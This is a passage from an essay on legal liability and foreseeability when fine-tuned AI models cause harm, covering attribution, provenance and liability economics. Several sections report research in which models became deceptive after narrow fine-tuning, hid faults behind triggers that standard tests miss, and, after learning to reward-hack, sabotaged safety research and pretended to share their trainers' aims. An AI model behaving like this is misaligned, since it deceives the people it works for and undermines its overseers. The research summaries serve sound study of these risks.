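Even a perfect replay can mislead if almost any further training would have brought out the fault. Suppose the original model in Case 1 never hides a failure, but the fine-tuned one does so in 20 of every 1,000 jobs. Judging by the replay alone, a court would put all the blame on the fine-tuner. Now suppose an expert fine-tunes the original model on honest insurance letters instead, and the resulting model hides failures in 15 of every 1,000 jobs. The misleading letters then account for only 5 of the 20, and most of the problem is that the original model turns dishonest too easily. This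 test should cost far less than repeating the pretraining, and a court should ask for it before clearing a pretrainer.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

In Case 1, the best evidence would be the misleading letters. Researchers can use training-data attribution to look for the examples behind a given output, often with influence functions, which estimate how the output would change if the model had trained without a particular example.

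In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how well influence functions trace a language model's outputs to its training text. They trained one model on a full set of text and another on the same set without the sentences that contained a certain feature, such as a point of grammar or a fact. For outputs that only the full model got right, they checked whether influence functions could pick out the removed sentences.

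The results varied greatly. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the right feature. For words such as "himself", the figure was at most 30 per cent, while an ordinary keyword search reached 100 per cent. For facts, it never exceeded 35 per cent. In a search for the sentences that had taught a model that Paris is the capital of France, for example, the method often returned sentences that mentioned only Paris.

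Some of the unexpected sentences that the method returned may still have influenced the model. A model can learn to use "himself" partly from sentences such as "the boy hurt his knee". Removing all the obvious evidence for a fact also had surprisingly little effect. In the larger set of facts, the share that the model got right fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. If a model can learn the same thing from many scattered examples, a company blamed for one set of examples may truthfully reply that the model would have learned it anyway.

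Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions could lead to "unwarranted blame", and other recent work supports their caution. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that several studies have found the estimates can be only weakly related to the real effects of changing a language model's training data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two ways to test attribution methods. One checks whether they rank known supporting examples highly, and the other checks whether they predict how a model behaves after retraining on random parts of the data. A court should give more weight to the retraining test, because it has to decide what would have happened without the data. For now, attribution seems more useful for helping investigators choose which documents to read than for proving what caused an output.

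### Finding the original model

An expert can replay a request only if she knows which original model to use. Companies don't always disclose this. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

The strongest evidence comes from a method in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, by Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025). Language models remember text they saw late in training slightly better than text they saw early. If a pretrainer shuffled its data and recorded the order, it can check whether a suspect model also remembers the later text better. An unrelated model should not, whatever its training data. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models. For all but six, the probability of a pattern this strong arising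 by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

A version of the test needs only a few hundred words or word fragments written by the suspect model, if the pretrainer repeats the last part of its training with the data in a different order. In Case 3, the debt collector's letters might be enough. But only someone with the pretrainer's records can run the test, and a pretrainer that might have to pay has little reason to help.

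Methods that compare how models behave don't need those records, but they can confuse similar training with shared origin. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) scored models by how much their predicted words overlapped. Models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48, while models fine-tuned from the same original scored only 0.39. In another test, the method ranked the true original among the top two candidates for all five models. That would help an investigator, but an innocent pretrainer could object that it had only used the same public data. A fair test of such methods has to include unrelated models with similar training, as *Stemma* (2026) does.

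Comparing weights directly to tell whether one model descends from another works well after light fine-tuning but not after very heavy retraining. In *AttnDiff* (2026), one measure of similarity for models derived from Llama 2 was 0.998 after training on 5 million word fragments but 0.51 after 700 billion. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) criticises existing tests for tracking subject matter rather than descent, and proposes a test based on patterns in the weights before training starts.

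Two other approaches could help a court decide whom to bring into the case. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to produce a short list of models that a given model may derive from, which includes all its true sources with high probability. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to recover the order in which models descend from one another, without their owners' cooperation. A court could use a model's lineage to identify the possible defendants, but not to determine which of them caused the harm.

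### The records each party would have to keep

Most of these methods depend on records that only one party can make:

| Party | Records to keep | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrainer | A copy of every version it supplied, its test results, the order of its training data, and saved weights from each stage | Replaying requests, proving descent, comparing stages |
| Fine-tuner | The exact version it started from, its examples and rewards, its training settings, and the weights it produced | Showing what it changed |
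| Deployer | The version it used, its instructions and settings, the documents and tool results the model received, and the outputs | Reproducing the conditions of the accident |

A pretrainer that hosts the model also has to record which version was running at each moment. Otherwise a routine update could remove the only version that misbehaved.

A copy of a model takes up little storage, which Hacker and Holweg put at gigabytes to terabytes. The full log that Zhang and colleagues' method requires needs far more. For a model with 100 billion weights, storing one two-byte number per weight takes 200 gigabytes, so storing them for 100,000 updates would take 20 million gigabytes. Logging is far easier for a company that trains only an adapter. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with language models, it added only 10 to 20 per cent to the training time. A sensible law would therefore require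 full logs of small fine-tuning jobs but only periodic copies from pretraining.

Companies also need a reason to keep records that may be used against them. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary store of original models. If a provider had not registered its model there, the court would presume that the model was defective or the provider at fault. The provider could rebut this with documents or by showing evidence confidentially to a neutral expert. Hacker and Holweg accept that this would need new legislation. A similar rule could apply to fine-tuners and deployers. A fine-tuner that had deleted its training examples would have to prove that it did not cause the change in behaviour, and a deployer without logs would have to prove that its instructions were harmless.

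A company could still show the court only the records that help it, a danger Zhang and colleagues mention. This would be harder if the company deposited a copy of its records when the model went on sale, before anyone knew what would go wrong.

### What would settle the question

A blind trial could show whether courts can rely on these methods. One team would train, say, 20 original models and five fine-tuned versions of each. It would plant faults in the pretraining of some, in the fine-tuning of others, and in both stages of a third group. Some faults would appear only in response to a particular instruction, and some of the bad data would be spread thinly through the training data. A separate team would receive the harmful outputs and the records in the table, and name the responsible stage. The organisers would then retrain the models without the faults to check the answers.

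The most important result would be how often the experts blamed an innocent company. Civil courts usually require only that an explanation be more likely than not, so a method that was right six times in ten might be good enough in law, but the wrong company would pay damages in the other four. An error rate below 5 per cent that did not rise as the models grew would be a much better basis for a judgment. If the experts did well on fine-tuning but poorly on pretraining, which seems quite likely, courts could rely on the evidence against fine-tuners but should be slow to accept it as proof that a pretrainer was innocent.

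The trial could also fail because training involves chance, which better methods would not fix. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the measured effect of removing a single example depends heavily on chance events in training. The organisers should therefore retrain each model several times, each time with the data in a different order. If the same training produced the harmful behaviour in some runs but not others, no expert could say for certain what one stage had caused. A court could then judge only how much a company had raised the risk.

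## Whether trainers can foresee what their training will do later

A victim who shows which company's training caused a harm cannot always make that company pay. In negligence, the victim must also show that a careful company would have foreseen the risk. Under the old scienter rule for tame animals, the victim had to show that the keeper actually knew of the danger. Foresight also matters for moral blame, since few people would condemn an engineer for an effect that nobody expected.

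Courts judge a company by what it could have known when it acted, so it matters when the training took place. Most of the relevant experiments are less than two years old. A fine-tuner that trained a model on misleading letters in 2024 could truthfully say that nobody expected the model to become dishonest about everything else, but by December 2026 that was a poor excuse. Pretrainers can still claim more convincingly that they didn't know what their training would do, because experiments on pretraining have given weak and sometimes contradictory results.

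### The kind of harm and the exact act

Negligence generally requires that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that happened, but not every detail of how it happened. In Case 1, nobody could have predicted that the assistant would misreport an upload and cost a client her export refund. But the fine-tuner could perhaps have predicted that the assistant would deceive people who relied on it, and that some of them would lose money.

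Whether trainers can foresee a harm depends on how broadly it is described, as it did with the horses that bolted. Any company can foresee that a model may misbehave somehow, but not that it will hide a failed tax upload. A court needs a description in between, such as a tendency to deceive the people the model works for.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gives a reason to judge foreseeability by fairly specific kinds of behaviour. Its test measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with similar overall scores often differed greatly in which behaviours had changed, and a low overall score could hide a large change in one of them. So if a model's lies harm someone, proving that its training was likely to make it worse in general doesn't prove that the company should have expected it to lie. A company also can't use a good overall score to show that lying was unlikely.

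### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave more broadly, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied in answer to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

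*Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026. According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

The researchers ran two control experiments. In one, they trained the model on secure code. In the other, they used the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned on their tests, so the original misalignment seemed to come from examples in which the assistant gave insecure code to users who hadn't asked for it, without telling them.

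*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment by accident. OpenAI's researchers called it surprising when they reproduced it a few months later in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 6,000 questions on each of several subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and trained versions of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Training on correct answers did no harm, but training on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

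The subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than the obvious ones. This counts against the fine-tuner in Case 1, whose letters contained convenient omissions rather than outrageous lies.

The fine-tuner has one good reply, which is that the user in its examples had asked for a letter that would settle a claim cheaply, so the assistant was doing what its user wanted. That resembles the control experiment with the security class, which seemed harmless. Unlike the code for the class, though, the letters deceived someone, the claimant. The reply became weaker still in April 2026, when Dubiński and colleagues retested the control with questions worded like the requests in the training data, as if the user were preparing material for a class. A newer model, GPT-4.1, gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, although GPT-4o did so only 0.3 per cent of the time. I therefore expect a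 court to be more sympathetic to a fine-tuner that trained its model in 2025 than to one that did so in late 2026.

### Predicting the spread before training

Since then, researchers have tried to predict where the bad behaviour will appear. Li and colleagues fed the training prompts and 822 test prompts into the original model and recorded the activity inside it. For each test prompt p, they calculated

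d(p) = 1 − cos(h(p), c),

where h(p) is the model's internal activity on that prompt and c is the average for the training prompts. The cosine is 1 when the two patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so d is a measure of distance. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for malice.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that prompts closer to the training data produced more malicious answers. Over 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance rose. For the original models, which had not had the bad training, it was −0.07. They also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict how well it behaved afterwards.

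This makes emergent misalignment look less mysterious, but it would not have given the fine-tuner in Case 1 all the information they needed. The method ranks prompts by risk once training has made a model misaligned, but it doesn't predict whether a new set of examples will make a model misaligned. Changing the format of the examples, for instance from advice to code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. Filing a tax form may also be very different from writing an insurance letter, in which case the method would have directed the fine-tuner's attention away from the harmful lie.

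The method also requires seeing inside the original model, which customers usually can't do when a pretrainer hosts the weights, as in Case 1. The same applies to detecting the "toxic persona", a pattern of activity Wang and colleagues found that sometimes revealed a problem before their ordinary tests did. A host that sells fine-tuning could look for this pattern in its customers' models, and a fine-tuner that downloads open weights could look for it itself.

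How far the behaviour spreads also depends on the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that it spread more from tasks the model had originally learned well than from tasks that were difficult for it. A company should probably worry more about training a capable model to do a familiar job badly than about training it on something obscure.

### Faults that ordinary tests miss

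The fine-tuner could have tested its assistant more widely and still missed the harmful behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish recipes that contained poison. The model behaved well on general questions, but some of its answers were misaligned when similar questions hinted at the sea. It gave misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with zero for the same complaint about a road trip.

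The effect was stronger with insecure code. When GPT-4o was trained on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless conversations, it looked almost perfect on the usual questions, but it gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time when told to format its answers as Python code. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 good examples. The good examples greatly reduced the problem, but 0.41 per cent of its answers were still misaligned under the same instruction.

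These hidden faults are easy to look for if you know what was in the training data, and very hard to find otherwise. A fine-tuner that has trained a model on poisonous fish recipes can ask it about fishing trips. A deployer has no reason to ask, and a pretrainer can do so only if it sees the training examples. Some companies that host fine-tuning apparently do check the examples, since Dubiński and colleagues thank OpenAI for letting them fine-tune without its usual safety filters.

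Before April 2026, a clean result on the standard questions was quite good evidence that a company had taken care. Now a careful fine-tuner should also ask questions that resemble its own training examples. The assistant in Case 1 lies on any subject, so even without such questions, a few office tasks that were bound to fail would probably have revealed the lying.

A fine-tuner that finds a problem can't assume that a few good examples will fix it, either. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 were enough after training on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller model that had learned to give risky financial advice. It seemed to recover after only 40 good examples, and to stay well behaved when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the apparent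 recovery disappeared, and more training on bad advice could make the model misbehave again.

Fine-tuning can weaken what a model learned earlier, even when the data contains no bad examples. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model on documents that encouraged compassion for animals. Its advantage over a model trained on questions and answers disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. Researchers have reported similar losses of safety training so often that a fine-tuner can hardly call them unforeseeable. The fine-tuner should repeat the pretrainer's safety tests on the model it intends to sell.

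### Learning to cheat

Companies also train models by rewarding successful answers, and a model may find a way to get the reward without doing the work. In a programming exercise, for example, it can make the program stop before the tests run. Anyone who designs such exercises can foresee this, because the training rewards whatever passes the automatic check, even if the model hasn't solved the problem.

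The later effects of training are harder to foresee. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming exercises where those cheats worked, taken from the company's real training. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious people and pretend to share its trainers' aims. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but up to 70 per cent of the misbehaviour remained in some tests where it acted as an agent.

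Oddly, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its other misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent. The model still cheated, but it no longer seemed to associate cheating with being bad. Anthropic has started using this method to train its commercial models.

Other teams have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models of between 7 and 120 billion weights. The models often learned to cheat, but did not reliably misbehave in other ways. Much of the increase in other misbehaviour came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague for breaking the rules. One small model did so 71 per cent of the time. In one version of the experiment, the largest model behaved better after the training than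 before.

In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b on a wide variety of exercises without telling the models about the cheats. Both learned to cheat frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Yet training hardly changed their scores on Anthropic's six tests of wider misbehaviour. The same models did become misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples. A reader commented that other, unpublished attempts had also failed.

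In *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026), Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. They used 103 programming problems whose tests were incorrect, so the model had to cheat to pass. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in general, but models trained on a version without the loopholes did not, nor did models told that cheating was acceptable.

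A company that accidentally rewards cheating during training can foresee that the model might misbehave more widely, though not that it normally will. That may be enough for negligence if checking is cheap. For example, if one training run in ten produced a dishonest model that cost outsiders 180,000 euros, the expected harm would be 18,000 euros per run, so a reliable test costing 5,000 would be well worth running. The company that sets the training exercises can also read the model's attempts at them, while a deployer who buys the finished model does not see them.

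### Numbers from a model that loves cats

When OpenAI's goblins spread from one model to the next, some of the training data contained the word "goblin", so the company could search for it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a preference can spread through data that never mentions it. They told one model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then fine-tuned a second model on the lists. The second model became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

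This effect, called subliminal learning, would have been hard to foresee. Fine-tuners often train models on text written by other models. Before this study, a fine-tuner that had read every line of its data and found only numbers could reasonably have thought the data was safe.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, have since found that the effect is fragile. In the open models they studied, it appeared only when they trained an adapter, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It was often weak if the adapter was too small or too large. They did not see it at all in Llama 3.1. (The original study also found it in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.)

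The instructions at the start of a conversation mattered too. In one experiment, where the trait was a love of wolves, the researchers told the student during training that it was ChatGPT. When the test included the same instruction, the student named wolves 97.9 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. Without the instruction, it did so only 13 per cent of the time. A fine-tuner that tested its model without the usual instruction might miss the trait almost completely, and its customers might then bring it out by adding the instruction back.

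A company that trains a model on the output of another model with a known fault should now realise that the new model may acquire the fault, even if the text looks innocent. A company that didn't know about the fault is much harder to criticise. In that case, a supplier who provided the output and knew about the fault would be more to blame.

### What pretrainers can expect

The internet contains many stories and articles about AI systems that lie or turn on people, and a model trained on them might learn that this is how an AI behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion words or word fragments. The researchers removed most text about AI from one model's data. They added invented documents, about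 1 per cent of the total, to the data of two others. The documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

They then described situations to the models and offered them two actions, one harmful. The table shows the percentage of times each model chose the harmful one. The researchers had based the invented documents on the first set of questions and had not used the second set.

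| What the model read about AI | Questions used for the documents | Questions kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of good AI added | 9 | 6 |

The good stories had a large effect, even on the held-out questions. The bad stories had a small effect on the other questions and none on the held-out ones. A model choosing at random would score 50, so most of these models did not behave especially badly. The researchers trained only one model of each kind because pretraining is expensive.

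All four models then had the same further training, including safety training. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good stories chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. But the model trained on bad stories now also behaved better than the ordinary one, which a pretrainer could hardly have foreseen. On this evidence, a victim would struggle to prove that training on stories about wicked machines had made the finished model worse.

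The effect is also weaker in larger models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test on a model about the size of its o4-mini, with 230,000 of the same documents in each version. The good and bad stories made the expected difference on the original questions. The difference mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations and in tests where the model acted as an agent. On some tests, the model trained on the bad stories did better.

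Fine-tuners can also easily undo a pretrainer's work. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught models to assign trading ships to routes according to a charter of fair rules. The main model, GLM-4.5-Air, read about 190 million words and word fragments on the charter. After fine-tuning on examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time when fairness and cost conflicted. When the researchers changed just 2 per cent of those examples, 164 out of 8,192, to favour profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13 per cent. The model still endorsed the charter when asked, so anyone who checked its values by talking to it would have noticed almost nothing.

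The pretrainer's choices can also change what a model learns from a fine-tuner's examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes two models that received identical fine-tuning but ended up with different values because they had been trained on different documents beforehand. A fine-tuner that doesn't know about those documents can't predict the result from its own data. A pretrainer that has added such documents should tell its customers.

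Training meant to prevent misbehaviour can also make it worse. Jose and Stastny wanted to stop a model that learned to cheat from misbehaving in other ways, so they first trained it on about 56,000 documents explaining that cheating in training was acceptable and helped developers find mistakes. When they asked the model about this, its answers matched the documents. After it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a cheating model that had never seen the documents.

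Pretraining data may still contribute to later harmful behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of the patterns that bad fine-tuning strengthens in four open models. They found many stories about villains and domination. But including such stories doesn't by itself make a pretrainer careless, since excluding them would mean discarding much of literature.

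The effect of filtering out dangerous knowledge is much easier to predict. A model trained on detailed instructions for making a biological weapon may repeat them, and removing them from the training data makes the model less likely to know them. In one experiment, filtering made a model ten times as resistant to learning such material later, which suggests that the benefit can survive a release of the weights. If a pretrainer left in the most dangerous text and someone used the model to make a weapon, the pretrainer could not claim that this kind of harm was unforeseeable.

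It is less obvious that a pretrainer should remove examples of bad behaviour. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good stories worked much better than removing bad ones. They also cite research in which models trained on some toxic text ended up safer, perhaps because they had learned to recognise it.

The pretrainer in Case 2 could have foreseen without any of this research that its model might invent figures, and a test that didn't let the model leave blanks would have shown this. The cold store could also have found out by unplugging a sensor for ten minutes.

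### What would show that a trainer should have known

A victim's simplest evidence of what a company could have foreseen is the experiments published before it trained the model. The closer the company's training examples were to those experiments, the harder it is for the company to plead ignorance. It matters whether the examples deceived someone, whether the user had asked for the deception, and whether the company used the same training method as the experiments on a similar model.

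An expert could repeat the fine-tuning several times on the original model and test each resulting model as a careful company would have at the time. If nine models out of ten lied and the tests caught them, the company should have known. If the tests missed the problem every time, the company probably wasn't careless, even though its training caused the harm. Repeating fine-tuning costs far less than repeating pretraining, so this method is much more practical in cases against fine-tuners than in cases against pretrainers.

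The fine-tuner in Case 1 chose to sell its model for general office work, so it should have tested the model on more than insurance letters. If it had sold only a program for writing insurance letters, and the bookkeeping firm had used it for tax filings, the fine-tuner's failure to test more widely would be easier to excuse.

A company's records may show whether it could foresee the behaviour. An engineer may have reported that the assistant hid a failure, or the pretrainer may have warned its customers about misleading examples. Large developers also run experiments they never publish, so they may know about a danger long before a small fine-tuner could read about it. A court should therefore order them to disclose their failed experiments as well as their successful ones.

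Records matter even more under a scienter rule. A published paper can show what a careful company should have known, but it doesn't prove that anyone at this company had read it. The victim needs something like an email, a test result or a complaint to prove what the company knew.

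## Who can best prevent the harm, and who can pay for it

Courts look back at what each company did to decide what caused a harm and who could have foreseen it, while economists usually ask how a liability rule will affect future accidents. A company that expects to pay for a harm has a reason to prevent it, so the loss should fall on someone who can prevent it cheaply and can afford to pay. With AI models, these may be two different companies. A pretrainer usually has the money but sees little of what its customers do, while a small fine-tuner knows exactly what it changed but may have almost no assets.

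### The cheapest avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. This usually means putting the loss on the party that can avoid the accident most cheaply, even if it did nothing wrong.

Suppose the pretrainer in Case 2 could spend 20,000 euros to find and correct its model's habit of inventing figures, while the cold store could protect itself with a separate alarm for 300 euros. The pretrainer has to correct the model only once, but every customer that relies on it needs an alarm, so alarms for 1,000 customers would cost 300,000 euros. If both precautions work equally well, the pretrainer is the cheapest avoider once 67 customers are at risk.

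In Case 1, the fine-tuner was best placed to prevent the harm, because it could have exposed the lying cheaply by testing more widely. In Case 3, the fine-tuner could have avoided the harm simply by leaving the refusals alone, but nobody can find the fine-tuner. A court therefore has to look to the party that could have prevented the harm next most easily, which is the debt collector, who could have chosen another model. The pretrainer could have prevented the harm for certain only by keeping its weights private, which would also have denied them to every honest user.

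A court that holds the wrong company liable may do little damage if the companies have contracts with one another. If the law makes cold stores pay for the harm, they can press the pretrainer to correct its model, or pay it to do so. But each of the 1,000 customers would prefer the others to pay, and none of them can ask for a correction until somebody discovers the fault. Calabresi later suggested, with Jon Hirschoff, that the loss should fall on whoever is best placed to compare the costs and act on the result. This test would tend to put the loss on companies with good information, which for a hidden disposition usually means the ones that trained the model.

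### Sharing a loss weakens everyone's incentive

The test is less helpful when preventing a harm requires several parties to act. A pretrainer's safety training does little good if the fine-tuner erodes it, and the fine-tuner can test much better if the pretrainer tells it what to look for. Dividing the loss between them has a drawback, although it seems the natural answer.

Take the earlier example of a test that costs 5,000 euros and prevents 9,000 euros of harm on average. If three companies always split losses equally, the one that runs the test saves only 3,000, and won't bother. In general, a company that bears a share s of the damages D will take a precaution costing c, which lowers the chance of harm by q, only if

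c < s × q × D.

The shares have to add up to one, so giving one company the full incentive leaves the others with none.

The economist Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no way of sharing a joint result gives every member of a team the full incentive to do their part, if the members can observe only that result and their shares must always add up to exactly that amount. He studied people who divide the proceeds of joint work, but the mathematics is the same for dividing a loss.

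One solution is to make the payments add up to more than the loss. Each of the three companies could pay 180,000 euros, with one payment going to the victim and the other two to the state. But the companies would then have a strong reason to pay the victim quietly and keep the matter out of court. The other solution is to look at conduct as well as the result, as a court does in negligence cases and when calculating the Shapley shares. A careful company then owes nothing, but it has to show the court that it was careful.

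### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem, and *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (Kovač, 2021) applies it to AI. A company that spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x), and the accident causes harm h. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. A strictly liable company with assets y smaller than h minimises x + p(x)y instead, so it takes less care.

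Suppose a fine-tuner can choose among three levels of testing before it sells an assistant that might cause a loss of 180,000 euros. The table shows the fine-tuner's average cost at each level, including the cost of testing.

| Testing | Price of testing | Chance of the loss | If it can pay in full | If it has 100,000 | If it has 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 18,000 | 10,000 | **6,000** |
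| Basic | 4,000 | 5% | 13,000 | **9,000** | 7,000 |
| Thorough | 8,000 | 2% | **11,600** | 10,000 | 9,200 |

Only the company that can pay in full chooses thorough testing, and the poorest does none. Money spent on testing can't go to the victim, which lowers the figures in the last two columns slightly but doesn't change the companies' choices. The limit on what a company can pay works like the noxal cap, except that it depends on the owner's assets rather than the model's value.

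Insurance can restore the incentive to test if the insurer can check the testing. A fair premium would be 18,000 euros without testing, 9,000 with basic testing and 3,600 with thorough testing. Once the company adds the price of the tests, thorough testing is cheapest again. But the law would have to make this insurance compulsory, because going without it costs the company with 60,000 euros only 6,000 on average.

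If the insurer can't see how well the company tests, it has to charge the same premium regardless, so the company saves money by skipping the tests. The victim still receives compensation, but the accidents continue. As Shavell pointed out, insurance may then make companies less careful, even though it discourages them from taking on too much risky business. An insurer can leave the company to pay the first part of each claim, but in this example that part would have to exceed 133,000 euros before the company chose thorough testing.

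Alternatively, the law could require every fine-tuner to hold 180,000 euros in assets. Nobody would then need to monitor fine-tuners' tests, but many small companies would have to close, including careful ones.

A popular model makes the problem worse because its copies can all fail in the same way. If 10,000 offices use the assistant in Case 1 and each causes a loss of 180,000 euros, the total is 1.8 billion euros. Few insurers would want to cover that, and even a large pretrainer might be unable to pay it. Kovač concludes that liability may not lead companies to take enough care if AI develops in ways its designers did not intend, and that the real choice is between ways of regulating safety in advance.

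### Rules for downstream companies alone

Regulators must decide which companies the safety rules should cover. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that covering only downstream companies can make products less safe than having no rules.

In this model, a pretrainer first builds in a level of safety, g. A fine-tuner then raises it to a final level, s, and the two share the revenue. In the simplest example, revenue equals s, the pretrainer's work costs g² and the fine-tuner's costs (s − g)². If the pretrainer receives a share δ of the revenue, its profit is δs − g² and the fine-tuner's is (1 − δ)s − (s − g)².

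The table gives the results when the two companies split the revenue equally. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety (a floor) for either company.

| Rule | Pretrainer adds | Fine-tuner adds | Final safety | Pretrainer's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.49 for the fine-tuner | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
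| Floors of 0.5 for the pretrainer and 1 for the fine-tuner | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a floor, Holmström's problem appears. The two would earn the most in total if each added 0.5, but each adds 0.25 because it receives only half of the extra revenue.

The floor of 0.49 backfires even though the product was already safer than that. The pretrainer knows that the fine-tuner must reach 0.49 to sell anything, so it builds in no safety and leaves all the work to the fine-tuner, whose profit almost disappears. A floor of 0.4 does more damage, because final safety falls to 0.4. A floor at or above 0.5, the level the companies would have chosen anyway, can't backfire. Laufer and colleagues prove that in any game of this kind, some floor on the fine-tuner alone will backfire, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue.

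Floors on both companies work much better in the example, and both companies earn more than before. The companies couldn't have relied on a promise to do this, because once the pretrainer had added 0.5, the fine-tuner would have earned more by adding only 0.25.

These results assume that safer products earn more, that each extra unit of safety costs more than the last, and that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the floor perfectly. The proof covers only safety, but the paper's simulations also include performance and show the same effect. In one simulation with three fine-tuners, a floor on the fine-tuners alone lowered safety in two of the three markets.

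The model's least realistic assumption is that a fine-tuner can add safety but never remove it. It therefore suits Case 2, where the cold store could add an alarm to a faulty AI model, far better than Case 1 or Case 3, where the fine-tuner did the damage. It also leaves out victims and damages. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares regulating only downstream companies to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while their suppliers have no duties, but adds that lawmakers can't use the model to choose between liability, audits and taxes.

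The closest equivalent in liability law is a negligence rule that applies only to deployers and sets a low standard of care. A deployer that meets the standard pays nothing more, like a company that meets a floor. Under strict liability, every further accident the deployer prevents still saves it money.

### Direct duties for those who modify models

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung ask whether regulators should supervise fine-tuners and others who modify models. All three work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford.

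Their best argument for direct duties is that a regulator could act against a company that removes a model's safeguards, instead of waiting for the pretrainer to do so. Honest fine-tuners would also know what the law expected of them, and even a simple register would show regulators who was changing which models.

The main argument against holding fine-tuners responsible is that there are so many of them. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them modified versions of others. Supervising all their makers would be expensive, and the burden would fall hardest on small firms. A fine-tuner may also weaken a safeguard without knowing it, and may lack the access to the model needed to repair the safeguard.

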